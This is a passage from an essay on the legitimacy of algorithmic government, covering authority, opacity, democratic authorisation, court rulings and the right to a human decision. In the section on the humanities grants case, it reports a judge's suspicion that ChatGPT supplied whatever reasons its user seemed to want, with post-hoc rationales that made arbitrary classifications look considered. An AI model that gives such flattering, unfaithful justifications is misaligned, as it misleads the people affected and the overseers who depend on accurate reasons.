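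A follower of Raz can reply that each citizen already has a reason to treat the others as equals, and that obeying democratic law helps her do so. Democratic law would then pass Raz's test, and a rule that bypassed the vote would often fail it. This seems a good reply, but it makes accuracy much less important, because a system could be right 95 times in 100 and still fail to treat citizens as equals. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz also discusses the complaint that he overlooked a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and considers whether consent or identifying with one's community could create that bond.

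The objection is stronger against public rules than against private tools. The plumber is dealing with her own tax return, and the software's record gives her good reason to defer to it. The benefits office has to decide how to weigh fraud against wrongly stopped payments, and nobody can measure how often a system gets this right without first assuming an answer.

### Lazar's three requirements

Raz and Darwall mainly discuss directives, which people can follow or ignore. Lazar argues that much of the power of software works differently. He distinguishes "extrinsic" power, which limits people's dealings with one another from outside, from "intermediary" power, which works inside those dealings. A law against harassment is extrinsic, since people can break it and risk the penalty. A messaging platform has intermediary power because it determines what its users can do to one another on it.

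Human go-betweens have always had some intermediary power. Lazar's example is Iago, who ruins Othello's marriage by controlling what he believes about his wife. Languages and legal systems have this power on a much larger scale, but no single person can easily change them. Software combines Iago's ability to adapt to each person with the reach of a language. Lazar does not count models that only inform a judge's decision about bail or an agency's decision about resources as intermediaries, but he thinks all power needs justifying in the same three respects.

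Lazar's example of an AI system that itself exercises power is a language model trained on its own feedback. One copy of the model writes pairs of answers, another ranks them against a list of written principles, and the developers train the model to prefer the higher-ranked answers. Lazar observes that Anthropic's first list for its Claude models, which it called a constitution, was full of overlaps and conflicts and gave no order of priority. The model therefore did most of the interpreting, and so helped to decide what its users could do with it. Anthropic's new constitution of January 2026 gives reasons and sets priorities among its aims, which removes part of the problem, but the model still has to apply it to cases nobody foresaw. In Lazar's view the company exercises power too, so it cannot use the model as an excuse.

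The three requirements are that power serve justified ends, that its holders follow legitimate procedures, and that they have the authority to use it. Procedures are legitimate if they let people limit their rulers, for instance by checking whether rulers follow the rules and challenging them when they do not. Authority must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, seems to meet the first two requirements, as Lazar finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But it lacks the authority to govern, since it exists only because Facebook chose to create it.

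Each requirement needs separate evidence. Accuracy and a good explanation of a particular decision both bear on whether a system serves justified ends. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a justification can show that a decision was permissible without showing that the right people made it in the right way.

Lazar also has an argument for authority that should appeal to people who care mainly about mistakes. Anyone who judges other people's cases will sometimes wrong them. If the community has authorised her, its members have accepted some of that risk, so they have less of a complaint when she errs despite taking care. A company that appoints itself cannot use this defence. The argument supports the benefits office that parliament voted for, but it does not cover the many foreign nationals in Britain who cannot vote in general elections and so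 had no part in accepting the risk they bear.

### Rules that enforce themselves

Lazar imagines a virtual society, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have removed every forbidden option. The software will not carry out a theft or an assault, and it blocks any message that breaks the designers' norms, so the society needs no police and no duty to obey. People would still want to know what gave the designers the right to choose the norms, so authority cannot be only a right to make laws and punish those who break them. Lazar calls the broader idea the right to govern, and thinks it gives other people a duty not to resist the government as such, though they may still resist particular decisions.

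Wolff's argument does not apply to Pre-Emptopolis. Its residents never do anything because someone told them to, so they never give up their judgement in his sense, but their judgement makes no difference to what they do. Raz's test does not apply easily either, since it depends on whether people would do better by following a directive, and Pre-Emptopolis does not need to issue any.

Under an ordinary speed limit, a driver whose passenger is bleeding badly can break the law and explain herself afterwards. If her car cannot go faster than 55 miles an hour, she loses that option, even if every police officer and judge would have excused her. On an ordinary day, she also loses the chance to keep to the limit by choice, so nobody can learn anything about her from her careful driving, or tell whether drivers accept the rule from the fact that they all follow it. Lazar similarly argues that when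 people could disobey a government but obey it, they show at least a minimal acceptance of those who govern them.

Automated enforcement can also leave people unaware of the rule itself. A law has to be public to work, because people cannot follow it unless they know what it says. Lazar calls publicity an "accidental virtue" of law, a moral benefit that results from how law happens to work, and the possibility of resistance is another. He compares these virtues to the fairness of insurance. As long as nobody can predict who will fall ill, lucky customers pay for unlucky ones, and insurance is fair to that extent without anyone planning it. If genetic tests made illness predictable, someone would have to deliberately arrange and fund that fairness. Similarly, software can enforce a rule that nobody has read, so the public will see the rule only if someone decides to publish it.

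Self-enforcing rules also need fewer people to carry them out. In a paper system, a minister who wanted to cut off thousands of families needed clerks to do it, and some of them might have objected, delayed or told a newspaper. When Australia's system cancelled job seekers' payments automatically, clerks had no chance to refuse.

Losing an option is sometimes worth accepting. Meta built a boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world so that others could not grope it. The users it protects gain a good deal, and only people who would have harassed someone lose an option. Removing an option seems most acceptable when nearly everyone agrees that the act is wrong and the software rarely mistakes something else for it. The invented benefits office does badly on the second condition, since one in five of its stops is a mistake.

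Lazar doubts that anyone could build Pre-Emptopolis, because old code is expensive to replace and no software is perfectly secure. But even if a few skilled people could evade the rules, most people could refuse only if the designers had provided a way. The car could have an override that lasts ten minutes and leaves a record, so that the driver has to justify using it. The benefits office could let any official delay a stop in benefits for a week under her own name. Some abuse of both would have to be accepted. Even with better design, whoever provides an override can withdraw it in the next update. Mill made much the same point about a despot who allows a free press but can take it away. People can break an ordinary law without anyone's permission, but a right to refuse software is secure only if the software's owner cannot remove it, for instance because a statute requires it and a court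 will enforce that statute.

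## The legitimacy of rule by algorithm

A claimant can ask what gives the benefits office the right to decide her claim, whether or not she has reason to obey it. Legitimacy is that right, and it is easily confused with other good qualities. An office may think it has answered her by showing that its software is accurate, treats groups of claimants alike and has the approval of most of the public.

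### Accuracy, fairness and approval

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that good performance does not give a system the right to make decisions for someone. An excellent investor, for example, has no right to take over an impulsive friend's money. Darwall makes a similar point about a financial adviser, who has no standing to demand obedience. In Lazar's terms, accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how people use power, so doing well on all three does not settle who should have it.

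Some philosophers deny that who should decide is a separate question, because they think power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. The example of the investor does not refute them, because the friend already has a right to manage that money, while nobody has a similar prior claim to run a benefits system, and somebody must run it. Stone and Mittelstadt's argument from equality is a better reply. If citizens are equals, anyone who decides for the others owes them a reason why she should be the one to do it, and they can dispute whether being better at it is a good enough reason.

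Separating the questions also makes sense of mixed cases. Apartheid South Africa's government had no right to rule, but it was justified in enforcing the law against murder. The invented benefits office might likewise be justified in stopping one of the 400 unfounded claims, even if it had no right to set up the system that found it. And an elected parliament can pass an unfair rule without losing its right to legislate.

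Stone and Mittelstadt think that a new program needs a fresh mandate only when it gives power to someone new or changes the power that someone already had. If the law already lets a company choose its staff, the company may use software to sort applications without one. Their example of a system that does need a mandate is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When American judges began to consult it before deciding whom to detain until trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state.

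Johannes Himmelreich, a critic of calls to "democratise" AI, objects that the state was already coercing people before it bought the software. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the parties or their powers have changed, and that the new relation needs its own justification. Taken literally, this is too broad, since a new form or filing system also changes what officials can do. A narrower test would be whether the software lets someone else settle a question that an authorised person used to settle. Under this test, a new justification would be needed if a supplier chose how strict the benefits software is, but not if it only stored the files.

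### What surveys can measure

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean people's belief that those with power over them use it rightfully. This idea of perceived legitimacy goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) thinks regulators should make perceived legitimacy an aim in its own right, because people cooperate with power they recognise as rightful. He expects that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a crisis if people did not accept its right to govern.

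Experiments suggest that people object most to software that decides alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany in which Starke and Lünich compared AI with human decision-makers. The 572 participants judged AI less legitimate overall. They considered it more legitimate when it supported people instead of replacing them, but consistently rejected decisions it made alone.

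Attitudes also vary by occupation. The same review cites a 2020 survey of 142 countries by Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, in which about 47% of business and government executives were positive about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of both manufacturing and service workers. Executives are more likely than workers to introduce such systems and less likely to live with the results. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so opinions may have shifted since.

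Questions about error rates come closer to the choices officials face. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports a survey that asked a nationally representative sample of Finns what rate of false alarms they would consider justifiable when software screens travellers for criminals and terrorists. The survey randomly assigned respondents to questions about air or sea travel. An equivalent survey about benefits could show the office whether the public would tolerate 100 mistaken stops a month. But most respondents would never have claimed the benefit, and none would have to defend their answer to a family that lost its money.

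No survey can show that an office has the right to decide, because the public may be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron had excellent reputations until people learned what they had done. Stone and Mittelstadt think that automated systems make this kind of mistake more likely, because people stop questioning a service they use every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep its workings secret. Low approval doesn't show that an office lacks the right to decide either, since people may distrust a lawful and careful system just because it is new.

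Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public opinion can, in practice, force companies and agencies to change, as campaigns against sweatshops did with Nike. A citizen's opinion can also help give an office its right to decide, but only when she expresses it through a procedure that can confer that right, such as an election.

### From rule by the wise to rule by algorithm

David Estlund set out a modern version of Plato's case for rule by experts in order to reject it. Its premises are that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people in every society are better than the rest at telling which those are. If so, decisions seem more likely to be legitimate when these people make them. Estlund calls such a system epistocracy, or rule by those who know.

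Estlund rejects rule by the wise because he thinks a government must be able to justify its power in terms that everyone subject to it can understand and could reasonably accept. Rule by the wise would fail this test because citizens disagree about who is wise and could reasonably suspect any group proposed. They might worry, for instance, that highly educated people share prejudices that nobody has noticed yet.

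Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extends this objection to software. An elite need not be wise about everything, he points out, or hold power permanently. People might defer to a group, or to a program, on a single kind of decision because it does better than they do. Algocracy, or algorithmic rule, can therefore develop without any machine seizing power. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
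2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher judges procedures by both their results and how they treat people. Accuracy therefore counts in a system's favour, but he concludes that the loss of understanding counts against it, perhaps decisively. He separates this worry from the more familiar one about privacy. An agency could collect data openly and with everyone's permission, and still reach decisions by a process that nobody affected could follow.

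Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Workers used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone could learn the layout. Amazon's software now puts each item wherever there is space, and workers cannot find anything without it, though they know what the system is for and that it saves time. He fears that public administration could gradually become just as opaque, starting with programs that are easy to follow and adding others until no official or citizen understands the whole.

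### How much people need to understand

The first premise is plausible only if it does not require too much. Danaher doesn't require citizens to understand the code, but he thinks it is not enough to tell them that a program identifies likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses, because a government that coerces people without allowing this does not treat them as moral equals.

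A letter saying that travel records show an absence of 13 weeks meets this standard fairly well, because the claimant can dispute the limit on absences as well as the dates. DWP's public record of its advances model falls far short, because it describes the model's purpose but not its design.

Few citizens could examine the factors behind an interest rate or a drug approval, and most people do not think this alone makes those decisions illegitimate. Danaher admits that people already rely on experts to explain public decisions. He calls this a compromise that society should overcome if it can, and he worries that relying on experts to interpret software would bring back epistocracy. That worry seems to confuse explaining a decision with making it. An independent statistician who tells the public that a benefits model is unfair to the self-employed has no power over anyone, and other statisticians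 can contradict her. It may therefore be enough for legitimacy that some people outside the agency can examine a system in detail and that everyone else can hear their findings and act on them.

Human institutions can also be opaque. An official may not know why she distrusted a particular claimant. Officials can also hide reasons they know, as they did after DOGE staff cancelled humanities grants with ChatGPT's help, though in that case a court order was enough to uncover the reasons. According to McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which explained how anyone had chosen the grants. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

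The same case suggests where software can be worse than officials. Justin Fox, the DOGE employee who ran the ChatGPT exercise, could explain under oath why he wanted the lists. But he had not defined "DEI" for the chatbot and did not know how it interpreted the term, so nobody could find out what standard it had applied to the grants. Officials, unlike software, can also object, and The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on such disagreement. The head of the humanities agency did object to some cancellations, though DOGE overruled him.

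Danaher's second premise, that algorithms limit understanding, depends on why a system is opaque. Abiri distinguishes opacity caused by complexity, when a model combines too many variables for even specialists to follow, from opacity caused by secrecy, when an owner withholds the details. A legislature can end secrecy by requiring disclosure, though Danaher expects companies and agencies to resist. Complexity is harder to remove. The criteria a model learns may be impossible to put into words, and agencies often build new programs on top of old ones that different teams wrote.

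A language model can now write a readable reason for any decision in seconds, but that reason is weak evidence of how the system reached its answer, and it can make an arbitrary decision look considered. In the grants case, Fox told ChatGPT to answer yes or no and to explain itself in fewer than 120 characters, so every project on his list received a reason. One project studied how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. ChatGPT classed it as DEI, and its explanation only summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI". McMahon suspected that the chatbot was supplying whatever reasons its user seemed to want.

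Abiri does not think every output needs its own explanation. Where one is impossible, he would have agencies publish stable principles on what a system will and will not do, send people short, plain letters about serious decisions, and give them a dependable way to have a case reviewed. This works well when software applies a rule, but less well with a statistical score, because an honest letter might have to tell a claimant that her file resembles past cases of fraud, and she can hardly dispute a resemblance. An agency could avoid the problem by using the score only to pick cases for checking and requiring a legal reason backed by evidence before anyone stops a payment.

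### Whether opacity is the real problem

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity does not in itself make rule by algorithm illegitimate. On his account, opaque government loses legitimacy because it results in rulers violating the public's rights or failing in their duties to it. For example, a minister who hides her reasons may fail in her duty to let citizens hold her to account. But an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. If it has none, the standards for judging a secretive minister apply with less force to an opaque algorithm, and anyone who thinks that rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a different argument.

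The first half of this seems right. People mind not knowing why their benefit stopped largely because they then cannot tell whether to appeal. The second half matters less for the systems that governments use now, since people are responsible for all of them. A benefits office that uses software still owes claimants a lawful decision, even though the software has no duties, and if the software's opacity prevents the office from giving reasons, the office has failed in its duty. Volkov's conclusion would have more force against an algorithm that governed with nobody responsible for it. Even then, the claimant could ask who had put it in charge, which is a complaint about authorisation and would stand even if the algorithm were perfectly transparent.

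### Resisting or adapting

Danaher gives two reasons for governments not to abandon algorithms, even if they threaten legitimacy. Abandoning them would be impractical because the technology is already so common that people hardly notice it, and it would also lose morally important benefits. Tax agencies with too few staff can use software to find evasion that would otherwise deprive public services of money, and in some fields statistical methods predict better than human experts do.

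Algorithms may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudices. He suggests that some members of the majority dislike automation because they could rely on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher does not go that far, because programmers can build their own biases into software. DWP's uneven referrals of non-UK nationals justify the same caution. But if a system reduces discrimination, a government that abandoned it to make decisions easier to understand would expose minorities to more discrimination for a benefit that everyone shares.

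Danaher therefore considers ways to keep the algorithms and restore people's part in decisions. Each disappoints him:

- **Human review.** Reviewers cannot check a process that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, they become the new elite.
- **Improving human minds.** Drugs or implants might raise everyone to the level of the cleverest people, but some systems would remain beyond even them.
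- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens with cameras and recordings can collect evidence about officials, but it would not help them understand a complex model.
- **A personal AI assistant.** It could interpret other systems for its owner, but someone else would have to build it, and governments and large companies would still hold most of the data.
- **Merging with machines.** This is speculative, and people who joined their minds to the system might no longer be the separate individuals whose participation liberals care about.

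He thinks that a mixture of review and enhancement has the best chance, and he is not optimistic about it.

The fourth of these ideas looks more useful now than it did in 2016, because AI assistants have become ordinary consumer products. A claimant can ask one to explain a decision letter and help her draft an appeal. But she can't use it to examine a model that the agency keeps secret, so she still depends on a law requiring disclosure. Danaher also fears that people would defer to their assistants. He cites chess, where a team of a human and a computer does best if the human doesn't second-guess the computer. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas a citizen may want help deciding whether a policy has the right aim. The assistant's superior calculation gives her much less reason to defer on that question.

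### Consent at the benefits office

Even a system that everyone understood would need a source for its right to decide. Consent is an obvious candidate, because a person who agrees to another's power uses her own freedom to create it. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary. Opacity makes informed consent difficult, because people cannot agree to a system they have never heard of, and many could not judge how it would likely affect them even with full documentation.

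The second condition is the bigger problem. If the benefits office adds a box to its form for claimants to accept automated checks, and refuses to pay anyone who leaves it blank, parents with no other income will tick it, and their agreement will mean very little. Better-off people can often choose another provider, so a theory based on consent would leave the poor most exposed to systems that had no right to make decisions about them.

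The office could offer a real choice by letting claimants have a person examine their claim just as quickly, with no penalty. That would give consent some weight, but people who intended to cheat could pick whichever route was less likely to catch them. The state also makes its eligibility rules for everyone, including taxpayers who never apply. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent suits services that people can reasonably do without, and a basic income is not one of them.

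### Reasons that everyone could accept

Perhaps actual consent is unnecessary if the state can justify its power by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The best-known account of this idea, called public reason, comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes his view that political power is justified when those who hold it follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. In his account, officials may appeal to widely shared beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science, but not to the doctrines of one religion or philosophy.

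Reuben Binns, who works on algorithms and accountability, applies this to automated decisions. He thinks that when a decision-maker and the person affected disagree, the decision-maker must be able to defend the system with reasons both could accept. At the benefits office, this would rule out a model that counted membership of an unpopular religion against claimants, or a setting whose only purpose was to increase the supplier's fees. It would allow the office to check travel records, because people who disagree about much else can accept that a residence benefit should go to residents.

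Stone and Mittelstadt reply that this expects more of public reason than Rawls did. He confined it mainly to constitutional questions because he thought shared reasons could settle those, but that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about detailed policy. For example, people can give public reasons both for making benefits software stricter, by appealing to the taxpayers who fund the scheme, and for making it looser, by appealing to the families who would otherwise lose their money.

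Binns can fairly reply that he describes public reason as a constraint on legitimate power, and a constraint can exclude bad options without choosing among the rest. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may settle more when a system has become part of society's basic structure, or when the people affected share many beliefs, as members of a profession may. For the benefits office, though, it leaves a range of acceptable settings, and someone must have the right to choose one.

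### Authorisation by vote

Democratic authorisation gives that choice to a procedure in which citizens have equal influence. Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on Kolodny, favour it because it can settle questions that people continue to disagree about. They answer the usual objection, that voters and politicians do not understand software, with a comparison to insurance. Legislatures decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer needs and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and they let insurers set the premiums. Legislatures could similarly set limits for automated systems and leave the technical work to experts.

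Some settings that look technical are value judgments. If parliament required only that a benefits office use reliable software, the experts would end up deciding how many innocent families should lose money to catch one more false claim. Parliament would do better to set a limit itself, for instance that no more than one in ten decisions to stop a payment may be a mistake. Statisticians could then look for the best way to meet it. An office that was wrong in one of every five such decisions would have to improve its software or stop using it.

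Real democracies never achieve equal influence, since wealthy people have more than benefit claimants do. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect vote can confer some. This is sensible, but it makes a vote alone weak evidence of legitimacy. A system that parliament approved after hearing from claimants is more legitimate than one that passed unnoticed in a long budget bill.

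Accuracy may still contribute to legitimacy in a limited way. Rubel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who thinks a decision can be legitimate because it responds correctly to what ought to happen, when people can establish what that is. When they cannot, she thinks legitimacy depends on democratic procedures. Evidence can establish whether a claimant spent 13 weeks abroad, so it makes sense to use whatever method determines this most reliably. Citizens would still have to decide together how many mistaken benefit stoppages to tolerate.

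Under Pettit's "tough luck" test, which Rubel and colleagues also describe, power is legitimate when people disappointed by a decision can put it down to bad luck instead of someone else's domination. A claimant who loses money under a residence rule she voted against can see her loss that way, provided she had an equal share of influence. The 100 claimants whom the software stops by mistake cannot, because the law their fellow citizens made entitles them to the money.

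### Legal tests of the right to decide

Courts usually approach legitimacy through related questions, such as whether a public body has kept control of its rules, made them openly and acted within its powers. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed the constitutionality of a statute that let agencies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators had objected that software able to learn would end up making its own rules. In Decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the statute but interpreted it strictly.

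Under the decision, an agency must tell people that an algorithm decided their case and, if they ask, explain its main characteristics. If it cannot explain them without revealing certain official secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People must be able to appeal to the agency, which must then reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm. The agency must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person how it worked in their case, in detail and in a form they can understand. So an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval cannot be the only basis for a decision.

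This includes much of what Danaher wanted and adds a concern about who makes the rules. An agency could still use a model that learns, as long as officials approve each change and can explain the result. The main gap comes from the word "alone", because the ban on self-revising algorithms would not cover a model that only picks which claims an official will examine. DWP's model does this, and it affects who has to wait for their money.

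The US state of Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people on low incomes at home. Nurses used to judge how many hours of care each person needed, until the state introduced software that sorted people into groups and set their hours accordingly. Some people lost many hours. The new method was legally a rule, just like a table of hours printed in a regulation, so the state had to give the public notice and a chance to comment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the method because the state had probably failed to give proper notice.

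The ruling did not depend on whether the software or the nurses judged people's needs better. It also required less than democratic authorisation, since an agency that publishes its method and reads the public's comments may adopt the method even if most of the comments are hostile. Still, disabled people and their carers would know the rule before it took effect and could tell the agency what it had missed.

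McMahon's judgment on the humanities grants most directly addresses who may decide. Congress had given the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities, whom the Senate must confirm, the power to award grants, and required the chair to take advice from a council of private citizens. The law also limited what the chair could do about grants already awarded. DOGE had no such power. No statute had created it, and the government itself had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory.

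In practice, two DOGE employees with no experience of awarding grants drew up the lists, marking about 1,477 grants for cancellation and sparing about 40. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, emailed them to ask that they spare more, but conceded that "it's your decision". They refused, then sent the cancellation letters themselves over his typed signature. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, but McMahon looked at who had actually chosen the grants. She also held that a president cannot use an executive order to transfer a power that Congress has given to someone else.

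Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that the government also tried to distance itself from ChatGPT by describing its answers as mere context for the decisions to cancel humanities grants. Judge McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An agency therefore cannot shift the blame for its decisions to software. McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

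A court of this kind can check only whether the law gave someone a power. If Congress passed a statute letting a body like DOGE cancel grants, that would cure the lack of authority, though not the viewpoint discrimination that McMahon also found. Her approach would still help a claimant at the invented benefits office if the law required an official to decide each claim. If the supplier's software made the decision and the official could not have changed it, the decision would not be the official's, even with the official's name printed on the letter.

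## The claim to a human decision

A claimant might want a person to decide her case even if software would decide it just as well. An official's name on a letter means little if software made the decision. Some laws support the claimant's preference. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a computer-generated risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

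In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq complains that lawmakers have neither defined this right precisely nor justified it clearly. People design, train and test the software, so in a sense every automated decision already involves human judgement. Huq concludes that the right must mean that a person exercises judgement after the software has classified the individual.

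The simplest defence of a right to a human decision, that people catch errors software misses, fails wherever software makes fewer mistakes. Huq thinks software is often more accurate on tasks that both can perform. His example is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human choices, which found bad pipes far less often. A right to a human decision even when it is less accurate therefore needs a different justification.

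### The same sentence twice

Imagine two burglars, Adam and Ben. Each broke into an occupied house at night, pleaded guilty at once and looks after a disabled mother. A judge sentences Adam to 27 months in prison, and an AI model sentences Ben to 27 months. Both give the same written reasons, word for word. The occupied house made the crime worse, while the guilty plea and caring for his mother count in the defendant's favour. Both sentences are correct, and the law authorises the judge and the model equally. If Ben still has a complaint that Adam lacks, it can't be about the result.

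### Judging the individual

Ben might complain that the model never judged him as an individual. The argument runs as follows:

1. Justice sometimes requires a decision-maker to assess a case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. A model trained on past cases treats a person as one more member of a group with similar features.
3. So only human judgement can give a person this kind of justice.

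Binns defends this conclusion under the name "individual justice" in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). On Binns's view, Ben's model settled how much Ben's mother's illness should count by generalising from other people's sentences, whereas Adam's judge could think about Adam's mother and ask whether anyone else could look after her.

The best reply, which Huq adopts from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, is that even good human judgement often depends on generalisations. Adam's judge may believe, from her experience with other defendants, that people who plead guilty early are usually sorry. Huq adds that designers can give a model details about the individual, and that governments already base seat-belt and vaccination rules on statistics about whole populations.

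Huq takes the argument more seriously when the decision concerns something that has already happened. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes on those odds that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and seems to see that it is. If the screen was not blue, the owner's mistake needs no further explanation, but the friend's does, because her belief was supposed to depend on the actual screen. Punishment based only on odds also deters poorly, since people face it whatever they do.

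Huq doubts that this gives anyone a personal complaint, because the interest in deterrence belongs to the state and because governments mostly use these tools to predict the future. Neither reason applies well to benefits decisions. Whether a claimant has been living abroad is a question about the past. She also has her own interest in having her honesty affect whether she gets paid. A score based on her resemblance to past fraudsters could stop her payments however honest she had been.

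In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen bases the right to be "treated as an individual" on something like this interest. She understands the right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. It permits statistical prediction as long as citizens can anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them. Many existing tools would fail that test. According to Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, an offender's risk score can be raised by facts such as parental neglect, financial stress and having been a victim of domestic violence. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, goes further than Jorgensen and argues that no adjustment for fairness or accuracy would make it acceptable to punish people on the basis of predictions.

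Jorgensen's right is persuasive, but it isn't a right to a human decision. If the model had added three months because Ben's father was a burglar, Ben would have a complaint, and Adam would have the same complaint if a judge did that to him.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who might one day be a defendant judges with that possibility in mind. Judging then becomes a form of self-rule, much as it was for Aristotle's citizens, who took turns ruling and being ruled. Ben's model doesn't meet this condition because it can never be charged with burglary. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only once there are robot defendants. They rely on this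 argument because they expect the defence of human decisions based on catching errors to weaken as technology improves.

The argument suits juries, their main example, better than it suits professional officials. Adam's judge could in theory burgle a house, but the risk that she will ever be sentenced as he was is tiny. A citizen who decides asylum claims can't seek asylum in her own country. Role reversal is also possible earlier in the process. The legislators who adopted the sentencing model and the engineers who built it would all face it if they broke into a house, which gives them some reason to make it fair. But they would have considered that possibility once, about sentencing in general, whereas a juror can imagine herself in the place of the person in front of her.

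In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that role reversal matters because it makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. The second claim seems too strong. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Tasioulas (2024) observes that legal rules can be merciful, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. A model could apply such rules. It would be harder to automate leniency that no rule-maker foresaw, which a judge shows because something about the defendant moves her. Not everyone wants judges to have that power, and Kant thought that letting offenders off was, with narrow exceptions, the gravest injustice.

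### Being heard

Tasioulas bases the case for a human decision on dignity. He defines the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal requirements, such as that laws be general, public, clear and stable, and that officials actually apply them. These requirements respect people's ability to step back from their desires, weigh reasons and act on the result. He argues that a decision that merely matches the law shows only part of this respect. The judge should reach it because the law requires it, after considering the person's arguments.

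He illustrates this with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*, who may both prescribe the same medicine. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The doctor who treats free people questions them, teaches them about the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree.

Tasioulas thinks machine learning resembles the hurried doctor. One system learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, so its answers could be right for reasons that had nothing to do with the animals. Software can also compose legal reasons after reaching a result in some other way, and he calls such reasons a kind of "fool's gold". The written reasons Ben was given might therefore have played no part in his 27 months. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh would still accept AI judges if their opinions persuaded a panel of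 expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did, because he thinks only the result matters.

Ben's lawyers could test whether the model's stated reasons affected his sentence by deleting the passage about his mother and running the model again, hundreds of times if they liked. If the answer is always 27 months, that reason made no difference. Nobody can run this test on Adam's judge, who may have settled on a number first and justified it afterwards. Language models also make the contrast between human and machine judges less sharp than in Tasioulas's examples, since they can read a defendant's plea and reply to it point by point. But even if the reasons did affect the sentence, that would not show that the model cared whether the sentence was lawful, and Tasioulas wants a judge who cares about that.

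Huq doubts that people have a general right to take part in decisions or to receive reasons. In criminal trials they mostly take part through lawyers, and the US Supreme Court turns cases away without explanation. If the law lists all the relevant facts, as with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, a person has nothing to add. But people who accept the list may still dispute the facts. The parents whose journeys home were missing from HMRC's records needed a chance to report those journeys. Software might have been enough if it could take in the new fact and restore the payment, so the interest in disputing facts supports a hearing more clearly than it supports a hearing by a human.

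Some people prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the judge might make more errors. Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist who works with criminal offenders, found this preference among them, though Dhami would prefer the algorithm.

### Someone to answer for it

Tasioulas has a further argument, about responsibility, which would apply even to a model that reasoned perfectly:

1. When the state takes away a person's liberty or income, someone should be answerable to that person for the decision.
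2. To be answerable for a decision, one must have weighed the reasons and committed oneself to it.
3. Software can't commit itself to anything.
4. So a person must make the decision.

He thinks this is partly why people who expect to lose still want their day in court. Even a losing party can value the fact that the judge considered the law and took responsibility for applying it.

Tasioulas calls it vitally important that people chose to use the software, selected its data and tested it, but he thinks this supplies the wrong kind of responsibility. The officials who introduced the model that sentenced Ben answer to everyone it sentences for the general choice to use it, whereas Adam's judge answers to Adam for his sentence of 27 months.

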